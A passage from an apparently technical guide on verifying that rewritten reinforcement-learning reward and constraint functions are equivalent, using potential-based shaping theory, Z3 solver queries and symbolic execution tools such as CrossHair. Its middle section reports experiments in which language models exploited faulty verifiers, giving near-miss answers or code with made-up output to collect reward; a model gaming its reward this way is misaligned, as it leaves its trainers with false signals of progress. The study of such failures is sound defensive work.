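Suppose a charging pad at distance 5 gives a reward of 0.03 for every step the vehicle stays on it, and the target gives none. Staying forever has a return of 0.03/(1 − 0.99) = 3 and driving to the target has a return of 0, so the vehicle should stay. The correct shaping term adds 5 to both returns, so staying is still better by 3. Without the discount in the shaping term, staying earns no bonus, while driving to the target one unit at a time earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴, or about 4.90. This is more than the 3 from staying, so the tidied code sends the vehicle to the target.

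If the engineer supplies λ and Φ, a solver can check the equation above as a one-step query. If nobody knows Φ, it is often possible to compute it. Take λ = 1 and let D = R₂ − R₁. If D is a shaping term, then on a transition that leaves the state as it was, D(s, a, s) = γΦ(s) − Φ(s), and therefore

Φ(s) = −D(s, a, s)/(1 − γ).

The solver can then test whether this Φ accounts for D on all other transitions. For the correct term, D(s, a, s) is 0.01 × `dist`, which recovers Φ = −`dist`, and the test succeeds. For the term without the discount, D(s, a, s) is 0, so Φ would have to be 0 everywhere, but D is 1 on the move from 5 to 4. The solver returns that move, or another like it, as a counterexample.

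In a single known environment, many more rewrites preserve the optimal policies. Proving that a rewrite does so requires the environment's transition probabilities and the set of optimal actions, so the claim depends on more than the two pieces of code. The equivalence can also fail if the environment changes. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A under either ranking, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

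Chance outcomes cause a similar problem. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and the original gives a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure. A rewrite that always gives 1 has the same expected reward, so it leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. But if the success rate rises to 90%, the original gives 1.8 on average and the rewrite still gives 1. Skalse and colleagues (2022) prove that, in general, a rewrite of this kind can match the original on average in a simulator and still have any expected rewards at all wherever the real environment's probabilities differ.

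Researchers who compare learned reward functions usually measure the distance between them instead of deciding whether they are equivalent. To compute their distance, EPIC, Gleave and colleagues put both functions into a standard form that removes any shaping, then measure how well the results correlate over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is 0 for functions that differ only by shaping and positive scale, and at most 1. For finite environments, they prove that a small distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward, but the limit is weak if the chosen distribution rarely includes transitions that the optimal policies make. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that EPIC gives no bound on worst-case loss as they define it. Their STARC distances do give one, but they depend on the environment's transition probabilities.

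For refactoring, a distance estimated from samples is a poor substitute for a proof. If the sample contains almost no collisions, the estimated distance between the original and the faulty rewrite will be close to zero.

### How strict to be

The main argument against exact equality is that it rejects harmless edits. A rewrite fails if it doubles every reward or adds a correct shaping term, although neither change can alter which policies are optimal. It also fails if a reward differs only in the last decimal place.

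But whether such edits are harmless depends on how the agent learns. Many algorithms maximise the reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy random, which encourages exploration. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that rescaling the reward can change the policies these algorithms aim for, but shaping does not. For example, suppose an agent chooses once between rewards of 1 and 0, and the bonus has a weight of 1. The best policy picks the better action about 73% of the time, or 88% if both rewards double.

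Other algorithms are unaffected by the scale of the rewards. GRPO, which is widely used to train language models, samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Doubling every reward has no effect on the result because the training code cancels the change, as the client does in Mora and colleagues' second example. A team that switched algorithms could lose that protection even if the reward function stayed the same.

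Adding a constant to every reward is safe in a task that never ends, because it is a special case of shaping with a constant potential. If episodes can end, this argument fails because the potential must be zero in terminal states. An extra +1 per step then gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

Shaping is meant to make learning easier. A rewrite that deletes a correct shaping term keeps the same optimal policies, but the agent may take far longer to find one, or may never find one. Skalse and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that practical algorithms often can't guarantee an optimal policy, and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not only the best ones. Shaping preserves that whole order too, so deleting the term would meet this stricter standard and could still slow learning.

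Experiments on language models suggest which reward errors do the most damage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums of decimal numbers. A program called a verifier gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. With a perfect verifier, the average reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. The researchers then introduced errors into the verifier and tracked how many answers were really correct.

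Random errors mostly slowed training. A verifier that consistently rejected correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

Wrongly accepted answers did lasting harm. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain relative error, the models soon gave answers close enough to pass. By about step 50 of 500, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and progress stalled. When it accepted anything that contained the word "python", the models began to write code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The overall error rate did not predict the outcome. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer led to fewer wrong acceptances at the start than accepting them on both sides, but the results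 were worse.

These errors were planted in a single arithmetic task, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of reward. But a refactoring mistake is also systematic. It gives the wrong reward every time the same kind of input comes up, and an agent can learn to seek out such inputs. This is a reason not to judge equivalence by how often two versions agree, and to be careful about where a tolerance applies. A verifier that accepts answers within 10% of the truth has a tolerance on the answer, but its reward for a near miss jumps from 0 to 1, so ε is 1 and the bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) is too loose to be useful.

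For an edit meant only to tidy the code, the best default is to require both versions to return equal values on every input that satisfies a written precondition. This requires no assumptions about the optimiser, and any counterexample is an input that anyone can run. A looser relation makes sense when someone changes the reward deliberately and can state the tolerance ε, scale factor λ or potential function Φ, along with the training algorithm that makes the change acceptable.

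With pass/fail rewards, the query is worth splitting into one search for an answer that the rewrite accepts and the original rejects, and another for the reverse. Finding either disproves equivalence, but Egashira and colleagues' experiments suggest that wrongly accepting answers is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting them. Wrong rejections can still do damage, because if the rewrite rejects every answer in some subject, the model gets no useful signal there and can't improve.

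## Turning two loop-free reward functions into one solver query

If neither version contains a loop, a single solver query can test whether both return equal values on every input that satisfies a written precondition. Writing the query takes five steps:

1. Declare one symbol for each input, and use the same symbols for both versions.
2. Translate each version into one expression for its return value, with an if-then-else term for each branch.
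3. Add the precondition.
4. Assert that the two expressions differ.
5. Call the solver.

Without the first step, each version would have its own copy of the inputs. The solver could then set `dist` to 0 in one version and 7 in the other, and return a meaningless counterexample. *PEQcheck* (Jakobs, 2021) presents a tool for refactored C code that follows the same principle. The tool shares every variable that neither version modifies, and compares only those that at least one version modifies and later code may still read.

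### The running example in Z3

The code below uses the Python interface of the solver Z3, to which de Moura, in *Z3 API in Python*, gives an introduction.

```python
from z3 import Ints, Bool, If, Solver, sat

# Step 1: shared inputs
dist, speed = Ints("dist speed")
collided = Bool("collided")

# Step 2: one expression per version
r = If(collided, -100, 0)
r = If(dist == 0, r + 50, r - dist)
original = If(speed > 10, r - 2 * (speed - 10), r)

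r = If(dist == 0, 50, -dist)
r = If(speed > 10, r - 2 * (speed - 10), r)
faulty = If(collided, -100, r)

corrected = (If(collided, -100, 0)
             + If(dist == 0, 50, -dist)
             + If(speed > 10, -2 * (speed - 10), 0))

def compare(a, b):
    s = Solver()
    s.add(dist >= 0, speed >= 0)   # Step 3: precondition
    s.add(a != b)                  # Step 4: the outputs differ
    answer = s.check()             # Step 5
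    print(answer)
    if answer == sat:
        print(s.model())

compare(original, faulty)      # sat
compare(original, corrected)   # unsat
```

`If` builds an expression that contains both branches. Each of the three `if` statements in the original becomes one line, and the early return in the faulty rewrite becomes the outermost `If`.

Passing the symbols straight to the Python functions doesn't work, although it would be simpler. The line `if collided:` stops with an error because a symbol has no truth value. The line `if dist == 0:` is more dangerous because it gives no warning. Z3's Python interface checks whether `dist` and 0 are the same expression. They aren't, so Python takes the `else` branch.

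For the faulty rewrite, Z3 returns `sat` and input values, such as the collision at `dist` = 0 and `speed` = 0 from the earlier table. Running the two Python functions on these values confirms that their outputs differ and tests the translation at that point.

For the corrected rewrite, Z3 returns `unsat`. The original's eight paths show why:

| collided | dist = 0 | speed > 10 | original and corrected rewrite | faulty rewrite |
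|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | 50 | 50 |
| no | yes | yes | 50 − 2(speed − 10) | 50 − 2(speed − 10) |
| no | no | no | −dist | −dist |
| no | no | yes | −dist − 2(speed − 10) | −dist − 2(speed − 10) |
| yes | yes | no | −50 | −100 |
| yes | yes | yes | −50 − 2(speed − 10) | −100 |
| yes | no | no | −100 − dist | −100 |
| yes | no | yes | −100 − dist − 2(speed − 10) | −100 |

In every row, the original and the corrected rewrite reduce to the same expression, so they cannot differ. The last four rows also show that, under the precondition, the faulty rewrite differs from the original on every collision except the case mentioned earlier where the two happen to agree (`dist` = 0 and `speed` = 35).

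A function with 20 independent `if` statements has over a million cases, but a solver rarely has to check each one. Bjørner and Nachmanson's *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers* illustrates this with the formula "x > 0 or y > 0, and x + y < 0". Z3 might first assume that x and y are both positive. Its arithmetic component finds that this contradicts x + y < 0, so Z3 records that the two can't both be positive and never tries that combination again. In a larger formula, one such record can rule out many cases at once.

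### Choosing a theory

`Ints` declares unbounded whole numbers. The choice of theory determines what a proof means and whether the solver is likely to finish. Bjørner and Nachmanson (2025), in *Arithmetic Reasoning in Z3*, list the worst-case cost for several kinds of arithmetic:

| Theory | Example from reward code | Decidable? | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear real arithmetic | `0.5 * dist + speed` | yes | polynomial time |
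| linear integer arithmetic | `2 * (speed - 10)` | yes | NP-complete |
| fixed-width bit-vectors | the same, on 32-bit integers | yes | NEXPTIME, a much harder class |
| nonlinear integer arithmetic | `weight * speed` | no | no limit |

These running times apply only to a list of conditions that must all hold. Once a formula contains alternatives, as it does after any `if`, even linear arithmetic over the reals is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every input. In practice, solvers easily handle formulas the size of the running example.

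Arithmetic is linear if it never multiplies unknowns together. If `weight` is a fixed setting, writing its value into the formula makes `weight * speed` linear, but the proof then covers only that weight. Nonlinear real arithmetic, such as `speed * speed` for a real-valued speed, is decidable but can take a very long time to solve. For nonlinear integer arithmetic, no procedure can always finish with a correct answer. Microsoft's *Arithmetic*, a guide to Z3, notes that the solver can still answer many such questions. For example, it can prove that two integers greater than 1 never have a product below 3.

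Z3 translates bit-vectors into true-or-false variables, one per bit. According to Bjørner and Nachmanson, this has worked well for 32-bit code but works less well at 256 bits. Real numbers in a solver are exact, so they don't behave like floating-point numbers, which solvers handle with a separate theory.

Reward functions that read a grid or a list need the theory of arrays, whose two basic operations are reading the value at an index and copying the array with one value changed. Solvers can decide formulas built from these operations, provided that the formula makes no claim about every index at once and the theory of the elements is also decidable. Strings are harder because programs that grade written answers often convert text into numbers, and formulas that combine such conversions with string equations and lengths are undecidable in general. If both versions use the same parser on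 the same text, the easiest solution is to replace the parser's result in both with one shared symbol.

Choosing the wrong theory can let the solver prove a false claim. Suppose a rewrite of the running example replaces `speed > 10` with `speed >= 11`. If `speed` is declared as an integer, the two tests are equivalent and the solver returns `unsat`. But if the simulator sends a speed of 10.5, the original subtracts 1 and the rewrite subtracts nothing. Declaring `speed` as a real number would reveal the difference.

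### Integers that wrap, and division that rounds

Python's integers have no fixed size, so modelling them as 32-bit numbers is a mistake that can produce a false counterexample. Suppose a rewrite replaces `speed > 10` with `2 * speed > 20`. The two tests always agree in Python, but in the 32-bit model, doubling a speed of 1,073,741,824 wraps around to −2,147,483,648, so the solver returns this speed as a counterexample. Running the Python code on that speed shows that the tests agree.

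False proofs are worse than false counterexamples because they give no input to run through the two functions. Suppose the reward is a game score that the original caps at 2,147,483,647, and the rewrite drops the cap. If the query models scores as signed 32-bit integers, no score can exceed the cap, so the solver returns `unsat`, which is taken as proof that the functions are equivalent. Python integers can be larger, and for a score of 3 billion the original returns 2,147,483,647 while the rewrite returns 3 billion.

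If the code runs on 32-bit tensors, bit-vectors are the right model. Integers are also safe if no calculation can leave the 32-bit range. In the running example, if `dist` and `speed` are between 0 and 1,000,000, every intermediate result is within about 3 million of zero, so a proof about integers carries over to the 32-bit code. A solver can check for overflow in a separate query. *FixedSizeBitVectors* (Barrett, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010), SMT-LIB's theory of bit-vectors, has included overflow tests for signed addition and multiplication since 2023. One version can use integers and the other bit-vectors, but Microsoft warns that this is slow.

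Integer division is another common source of errors. Python and C round −7 ÷ 2 differently, as mentioned earlier, and SMT-LIB follows a third rule:

| Convention | 7 ÷ 2 | −7 ÷ 2 | 7 ÷ −2 | −7 ÷ −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python's `//` (rounds down) | 3 | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| C's `/` (rounds toward zero) | 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| SMT-LIB's `div` | 3 | −4 | −3 | 4 |

Python's *Numeric Types* states that integer division always rounds toward minus infinity. *Ints* (Tinelli, 2010) defines SMT-LIB's integer division so that the remainder is never negative, which gives the same result as Python whenever the divisor is positive. For a negative divisor, flipping both signs first is enough, so `If(b > 0, a / b, (-a) / (-b))` reproduces Python's `a // b` for all nonzero `b`.

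Using C's rule for Python code can also lead to a false proof. Suppose the original rewards progress with `(old - new) // 2`, and the rewrite computes `-((new - old) // 2)`. The two are always equal if division rounds toward zero, as in C. But Python rounds down, so moving from distance 7 to distance 0 earns 3 from the original and 4 from the rewrite.

Switching from integers to bit-vectors in Z3 introduces this mistake even if the formula stays the same. For integers, Z3's `/` follows SMT-LIB's `div`. For bit-vectors, as Z3's *BitVecRef Class Reference* documents, `/` is signed division, which rounds toward zero, while the remainder `%` takes the sign of the divisor. Multiplying the quotient by the divisor and adding the remainder therefore no longer always gives the original number. For −7 and 2, `/` gives −3 and `%` gives 1, but −3 × 2 + 1 is −5, not −7.

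### Exceptions, missing values and side effects

A reward function can do more than return a number. Consider a bonus for being close to the target:

```python
def original_bonus(dist):
    bonus = 100 // dist
    return bonus if dist > 0 else 0

def rewritten_bonus(dist):
    return 100 // dist if dist > 0 else 0
```

When `dist` is 0, the original stops with a `ZeroDivisionError` and the rewrite returns 0. Both translate into `If(dist > 0, 100 / dist, 0)`, so a query that compares only the values returns `unsat` despite this difference. Division by zero never raises an error in a solver. Microsoft explains that Z3 leaves the result unspecified for integers, so the solver may choose any value. For unsigned bit-vectors, SMT-LIB defines the result as a number whose bits are all 1. Barrett (2017) announced this change in *QF_BV and division by zero*.

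The solution is to give each version a second output that is true when the code raises an exception. The versions differ if only one of them raises an exception, or if neither does and the values differ:

```python
# further imports: Or, And, Not, BoolVal
raises_1, raises_2 = (dist == 0), BoolVal(False)
value_1 = If(dist > 0, 100 / dist, 0)
value_2 = If(dist > 0, 100 / dist, 0)

s = Solver()
s.add(dist >= 0)
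s.add(Or(raises_1 != raises_2,
         And(Not(raises_1), value_1 != value_2)))
print(s.check())   # sat, with dist = 0
```

If the training loop handles different exceptions differently, a number identifying the exception type can replace the truth value. Many equivalence checkers leave exceptions out. For example, Jakobs defines two programs as partially equivalent if their outputs agree whenever both finish normally. Under this definition, a rewrite that crashes on every input is partially equivalent to any original.

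Missing values need similar treatment. If a sensor can return `None` instead of a distance, the input becomes a Boolean symbol for whether the reading is missing and an integer symbol for the distance. This catches a common Python mistake, which is shortening `if dist is not None:` to `if dist:`. The shorter condition is also false when `dist` is 0, so the rewrite treats a vehicle at its target as one with a missing reading. The solver returns "not missing, `dist` = 0" as a counterexample.

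Side effects become additional inputs and outputs. If the function stores the previous distance, the value stored at the start of the step is a shared input, and the value each version stores by the end is an output to compare. The state of a random number generator is also both an input and an output, because a rewrite that draws one fewer number changes every later draw.

Which side effects to include depends on what other code can read. *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (Namjoshi and Tabajara, 2019) describes a program that overwrites a secret key with zero after using it. The compiler removes the overwrite because it doesn't affect the output, so the key stays in memory, where an attacker may find it. Reward code has a similar risk if it deletes the reference answer from a shared record after grading. A rewrite that omits the deletion returns the same rewards, but a later step might copy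 the answer into the model's prompt.

### When the solver returns `unknown`

On nonlinear formulas, Z3 may return `unknown` or run forever, so a time limit is sensible. `s.set("timeout", 60000)` stops the search after a minute, and `s.reason_unknown()` then gives the cause. If more time doesn't help, the query has to be made easier for Z3 to solve.

One way to simplify the query is to replace a nonlinear term with a new symbol. Suppose both versions subtract `mass * speed * speed`. Replacing this product with `energy` in both expressions makes them linear. An `unsat` result still proves equivalence because it holds for every value of `energy`, including the product's actual value. But a counterexample may be false. For instance, the solver might assign `energy` a negative value, which the product can't have if the mass is positive. Adding the condition `energy >= 0` rules out that counterexample.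 If the versions write the product differently, a separate query has to show that the two forms are equal.

Treating integers as real numbers involves the same trade-off. If no real inputs make the outputs differ, no integer inputs do either, as long as the formula contains no integer division. But the solver may return a counterexample with non-integer values. For example, if the outputs differ only when two inputs greater than 1 have a product below 3, the solver could return 1.5 and 1.5, even though no integers meet that condition.

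Another way is to split the query into cases. If `gear` is an integer from 1 to 8, the nonlinear term `gear * speed` becomes linear once `gear` is fixed, so eight easy queries can replace one hard one. Z3 does something similar by itself when a variable's bounds are at most 4 apart, as Bjørner and Nachmanson describe. Splitting doesn't weaken the claim as long as every query returns `unsat` and the cases together cover the whole precondition. However, the number of queries doubles with every yes-or-no condition used for splitting.

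The third way is to narrow the precondition, for example to speeds from 0 to 300. This often helps most, but the proof then doesn't cover speeds outside that range.

Nonlinear integer queries are also unpredictable. Bjørner and Nachmanson call Z3's methods for them "still very fragile" and suggest that running several attempts in parallel can help. One `sat` or `unsat` result is enough, so the only downside is the extra computing time.

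### Constraint functions: looser or tighter

A constraint function that returns True or False divides all inputs into permitted and forbidden ones. Two such functions are equivalent if neither permits an input that the other forbids. One query, `original != rewrite`, could test this, but its counterexample would show a difference in only one direction. As with pass/fail rewards, two one-way queries reveal more:

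```python
limits = And(dist >= 0, speed >= 0)
loosened  = And(limits, rewrite, Not(original))
tightened = And(limits, original, Not(rewrite))
```

If the first is `sat`, the rewrite permits something that the original forbids. If the second is `sat`, the rewrite forbids something that the original permits. Take a vehicle that may drive at up to 10, or up to 3 when it is within 5 units of its target:

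```python
def permitted(dist, speed):
    limit = 3 if dist < 5 else 10
    return speed <= limit
```

Four possible rewrites give four different results:

| Rewrite | `loosened` | `tightened` |
|---|---|---|
| `speed <= 3 or (dist >= 5 and speed <= 10)` | unsat | unsat |
| `speed <= (3 if dist <= 5 else 10)` | unsat | sat, e.g. `dist` = 5, `speed` = 10 |
| `speed <= 10` | sat, e.g. `dist` = 0, `speed` = 10 | unsat |
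| `speed <= (10 if dist < 5 else 3)` | sat, e.g. `dist` = 0, `speed` = 10 | sat, e.g. `dist` = 5, `speed` = 10 |

The first rewrite looks quite different from the original but is equivalent. The last rewrite swaps the two limits, so it is too loose near the target and too strict elsewhere.

If a rewrite is meant only to tidy the code, both queries must return `unsat`. If it tightens a constraint on purpose, only `loosened` has to return `unsat`. This weaker requirement is a form of refinement. A function that always returns False also meets it, so a second check should confirm that the rewrite still permits the steps needed to complete the task.

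Both queries compare the versions input by input, which is stricter than asking whether each version is safe overall. Namjoshi and Tabajara similarly require every violation in the rewrite to match one in the original, with the same inputs and the same cause. They explain that requiring the rewrite to be secure only if the original was would be too weak. If the original already leaks whether a key is valid, it isn't secure, so that rule would accept a rewrite that leaks the whole key. Likewise, a rewritten constraint that permits a new dangerous step should fail the check, even if the original wrongly permits a different one.

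Some constraint functions return the size of the violation instead of True or False, so two versions can forbid the same inputs and still differ. At a speed of 15, `max(0, speed - 10)` returns 5, while `1 if speed > 10 else 0` returns 1. If training limits the total violation over an episode, the second version lets the vehicle drive at 15 for five times as many steps before the total reaches the limit. For these functions, the one-way queries compare the returned numbers. The rewrite is looser wherever it returns a smaller violation than the original, and tighter wherever it returns a larger one.

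## Comparing real code by symbolic execution

The Z3 queries so far require translating both versions into formulas by hand, and a mistake in the translation can lead to a false proof. Symbolic execution derives the formulas from the code. A tool runs both versions on the same symbolic inputs and records the path condition and output of every path. It then compares the outputs for each pair of paths, one from each version, that the same input can follow.

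### Pairs of paths

The original reward function has eight paths, and so does the corrected rewrite, which makes 8 × 8 = 64 pairs. Most of these pairs are impossible. For example, no input can take a path with `collided` true through one version and a path with `collided` false through the other. A pair is jointly feasible if at least one input satisfies both path conditions. Both versions test the same three conditions, so each path has exactly one feasible partner, and only 8 of the 64 pairs remain. For each of them, the solver looks for an input that satisfies

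(path condition in the original) and (path condition in the rewrite) and (the outputs differ).

The solver returns `unsat` for all eight feasible pairs, which proves that the versions are equivalent. The faulty rewrite has five paths, so there are 40 pairs, and again eight are feasible. The solver returns `unsat` for the four pairs without a collision. It finds a counterexample for each of the other four, which combine one of the original's collision paths with the rewrite's early return.

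*cozy* (Helbling, Leach-Krouse and colleagues, 2025) describes a quick way to discard impossible pairs. When two path conditions contradict each other, the solver can return an unsat core, a minimal set of conditions that can't all hold, such as "`collided` is true" and "`collided` is false". The tool stores the core and skips every later pair that contains it. The running example has three such contradictions, one per condition, so three solver calls rule out all 56 impossible pairs. Helbling and colleagues also prove that after a complete exploration, every path in one version has at least one feasible partner in the other, because every input takes some path through each. A path without a partner is therefore a sign that the exploration missed something.

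The number of paths doubles with every independent branch, a problem known as path explosion. With 20 branches, each version has 2²⁰ paths, or about a million, and there are about 1.1 trillion pairs. At a thousandth of a second per pair, checking them all would take 35 years. Unsat cores reduce the work of checking pairs, but the tool still has to run a million paths for each version. The single Z3 query in the previous section avoids this problem because its formula doesn't list the paths.

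Many reward functions allow a simpler solution because they add up separate terms. If the 20 branches are spread evenly over four terms, comparing the functions term by term requires exploring 4 × 2⁵ = 128 paths in each. If every term agrees, the sums agree too. But a rewrite can move an amount from one term to another without changing the total, and then the tool has to compare the sums.

### Tools for Java, C and compiled programs

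In 2008, Person and colleagues introduced differential symbolic execution, a method for comparing two versions of a Java program. As Person and Dwyer explain in *Generalized Abstract Symbolic Summaries*, the method turns each version into a symbolic summary, which lists the conditions and effects of each path. Entries that match across the two summaries cancel out, and the rest describe the inputs for which the behaviour changed and how it changed. A poster by Person shows the result for two versions of a function, `match`. The older version throws an exception if either argument is null, while the newer one returns true if both are null and false if only one is.

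The method replaces each block of code that is the same in both versions with uninterpreted functions of the values the block reads, instead of running it. This lets it handle an unchanged loop without limiting the number of iterations, but it can also cause false alarms. Suppose the original reward function calls `route_length(a, b)` and the rewrite calls `route_length(b, a)`. Even if the route is equally long in both directions, the solver finds a difference, because an uninterpreted function can return different values when its arguments are swapped.

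*Differential symbolic execution* (Person, 2009) describes a method that supports several types of equivalence. Helbling and colleagues note that one of the method's comparisons requires the path conditions to match, which can flag harmless changes. If a rewrite of the running example handled speeds above 20 in a separate branch but subtracted the same amount, its path conditions would change even though its rewards stayed the same. Comparing outputs on feasible pairs avoids this problem.

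Later tools still use symbolic summaries. *Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis* (2026) uses them to classify two programs as equivalent, totally non-equivalent or partially equivalent. The faulty rewrite would be partially equivalent, because it agrees with the original whenever there is no collision.

*Practical, low-effort equivalence verification of real code* (Ramos and Engler, 2011) presents UC-KLEE, a tool that checks whether two C functions supplied by the user are equivalent. The tool creates symbolic arguments, including any data structures they point to. It runs the first function, restores the memory to its earlier state, and runs the second. It keeps the path condition from the first run, so the second run can follow only paths consistent with that condition. At the end of each path, the solver checks that both functions return the same value and leave the same contents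 in all memory reachable from their arguments and results. If one function crashes, the other has to crash with the same type of error.

Ramos and Engler gave each pair of functions up to 10 minutes:

| | two independent C libraries | two releases of one library |
|---|---|---|
| pairs checked | 143 | 203 |
| verified | 66 | 84 |
| different | 57 | 20 |
| no difference before the time limit | 15 | 30 |
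| stopped by a limitation of the tools | 5 | 69 |

"Verified" means that UC-KLEE explored every path for a single call, up to a fixed input size. Both functions in one verified pair find the lowest bit set to 1 in a number. One tests the bits one at a time in a loop, while the other repeatedly halves the search range. UC-KLEE covered all 33 paths in 6.8 seconds.

At least 7 of the 57 differences between the independent libraries were real bugs, but others were harmless. For instance, the C standard lets `isdigit` return any nonzero number for a digit, so two correct versions can return different numbers. Ramos and Engler removed the false alarms for `isdigit` and 11 similar functions with a five-line filter that converts every nonzero result to 1. The same approach works for a reward function if the training code uses only the sign of the reward, or clips it.

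Helbling and colleagues' tool, cozy, compares compiled programs, which is useful when the source code of a simulator or grader isn't available. It checks registers, memory and side effects such as printed output. They used it to compare 15 functions from a Linux program with copies that contained extra code for a testing tool, and it verified that the extra code didn't change any function's observable behaviour. No function had more than 58 paths, and the slowest comparison took about a minute. If a program has loops that might not end, the user can limit the number of iterations, but the result then covers only runs within that limit.

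### CrossHair for Python

Most reward code for language models and robots is in Python, where the most direct option is CrossHair and its `diffbehavior` command. The user adds type annotations to both functions and names them on the command line:

```python
# rewards.py
def original(dist: int, speed: int, collided: bool) -> int:
    ...

def faulty_rewrite(dist: int, speed: int, collided: bool) -> int:
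    ...
```

```
$ crosshair diffbehavior rewards.original rewards.faulty_rewrite
```

The annotations determine which symbols CrossHair creates. *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026) explains that an `int` argument becomes an object that behaves like a Python integer but holds a Z3 expression. When the code reaches an `if`, CrossHair follows one feasible branch and leaves the other to a later run. So the lines `if collided:` and `if dist == 0:`, which failed with plain Z3 symbols, work without translation.

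CrossHair's manual illustrates the command with two functions that remove item `i` from a list `a`. One uses `a[i:i+1] = []`, and the other uses `a[:] = a[:i] + a[i+1:]`. CrossHair finds that they differ when `a` is `[9, 0]` and `i` is `-1`: the first leaves the list unchanged, and the second turns it into `[9, 9, 0]`. Neither function returns anything, so comparing only return values would have missed the difference. CrossHair also compares the arguments after each call, so it must be able to copy them and test them for equality.

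By default, CrossHair stops after five consecutive runs without significant progress in exploring the code. The option `--max_uninteresting_iterations` raises this limit, and the manual suggests values in the hundreds or thousands for searches lasting hours. Alternatively, `--per_condition_timeout` sets a limit in seconds of processor time. CrossHair then limits each path to the square root of that number, so a limit of 100 seconds allows 10 seconds per path.

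Another option, `--exception_equivalence`, determines when two exceptions count as the same. `ALL` treats all exceptions as equivalent, `SAME_TYPE` requires the same type, and `TYPE_AND_MESSAGE` also requires the same message. `SAME_TYPE` suits a refactoring that rewords error messages, provided no other code reads them.

One way to state a precondition is to put the same assertion, such as `assert dist >= 0`, in both functions. Both versions then fail in the same way on inputs that violate the precondition, so CrossHair finds no difference on those inputs. But in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that assertions create extra failure paths, which use up search time. They instead added the conditions directly to Z3's assumptions, which raised the accuracy of CrossHair's comparisons from 72% to 87% on a set of programming-contest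 problems.

### Why "no differences found" is not a proof

If CrossHair finds no differences, it prints "No differences found" and the number of runs it attempted, which is 15 in one of the manual's examples. The manual warns that failing to find a counterexample doesn't guarantee equivalence, and that CrossHair probably won't detect differences in complex code.

Cho and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often CrossHair is wrong. They had language models write several Python solutions to each problem, then used CrossHair to group the solutions that behaved alike. Each comparison had a 15-second limit, and a pair counted as equivalent if CrossHair found no counterexample. Among pairs with at least one correct solution, CrossHair agreed with the benchmark's own tests about 88% of the time on average. It can miss a difference because the search is short, or report one that isn't real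 because the input is invalid. This is good enough for choosing among candidate solutions, but not for approving a change to a reward function.

CrossHair can be wrong even when it reports that it has covered every path. In a discussion in CrossHair's GitHub repository, a user compared two versions of a function that calls the method `action` on its argument and returns the argument's `num` field. In the old version, `action` adds 2 to `num`, and in the new version it adds 4. CrossHair found no difference and reported "All paths exhausted, functions are likely the same!" It had created one object and passed it to both versions of the function, so both ran the same copy of `action`. When the user compared the two `action` methods directly, CrossHair found the difference immediately.

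Reward functions are prone to this error because they often take a `state` object and call methods such as `state.distance()`. If a rewrite changes that method, comparing only the reward functions can miss the change. Comparing the methods separately solves this, as does passing plain numbers instead of the object.

Other gaps come from CrossHair itself. Its *Changelog* describes a bug, since fixed, that made CrossHair approve some code that had counterexamples. Another bug could make it treat a path with unpredictable behaviour as fully explored. CrossHair usually treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, so it can miss rounding differences. Loops over inputs of any length may create endless paths, which the search can never fully cover.

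For the corrected rewrite, the Z3 query therefore gives a stronger result than `diffbehavior`. But CrossHair runs the actual Python code, so it can reveal a mistake in the hand translation. Using both takes little effort for a function this small.

### An answer grader

Suppose a language model gets a reward for answering 42. The original grader converts the answer to an integer, and someone simplifies it to a comparison of text:

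```python
def original_grader(s: str) -> bool:
    return int(s) == 42

def rewritten_grader(s: str) -> bool:
    return s.strip() == "42"
```

Both accept `"42"`, with or without spaces around it, and both reject `"41"`. A test suite with only such answers would pass. But Python's `int` accepts more ways of writing a number than the rewrite does:

| answer | original | rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| `"42"` | True | True |
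| `" 42 "` | True | True |
| `"41"` | False | False |
| `"042"` | True | False |
| `"+42"` | True | False |
| `"4_2"` | True | False |
| `"abc"` | raises `ValueError` | False |

The rewrite is stricter about `"042"`, `"+42"` and `"4_2"`, so a model that writes a plus sign would lose its reward. The effect might be small if the model learns to avoid such formats, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, but the rewrite still changes the reward.

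Whether `"abc"` matters depends on the training code. If nothing catches the exception, the original stops the run and the rewrite doesn't. If the training loop catches it and gives no reward, the two versions have the same effect on this answer. Even `--exception_equivalence ALL` doesn't cover this case, because it treats exceptions as equal to each other, not to a returned value. The solution is to compare the original as the training loop uses it:

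```python
def original_as_used(s: str) -> bool:
    try:
        return original_grader(s)
    except ValueError:
        return False
```

The wrapper also makes the search more useful. Almost any string triggers the exception, so CrossHair is likely to find that difference first. Once the wrapper removes it, any counterexample is an answer that one version accepts and the other rejects.

Checking `s.isdigit()` before calling `int(s)` doesn't always prevent a `ValueError`, because `isdigit` accepts the superscript "²" and `int` doesn't. Granberry and colleagues found this pattern in a popular data-analysis application, where it caused a server error. CrossHair found the problem because it searches for inputs that pass the first check and fail the next. Random fuzzing could take much longer to try the right character.

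### Isolating the reward logic

Real reward functions are rarely as self-contained as these examples. Granberry and colleagues ran CrossHair on 5,406 functions from 11 Python web applications, checking each function against a written specification instead of a second version. Without preparation, CrossHair could execute only 4.5% of them, mainly because the code needed a database or a web framework. After a coding agent wrote replacements for these, CrossHair could execute 81%, but it explored every path in only 3.6% of the functions. These results are for web code, but reward code often depends on a simulator in much the same way.

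| Obstacle | Effect on the comparison | Remedy |
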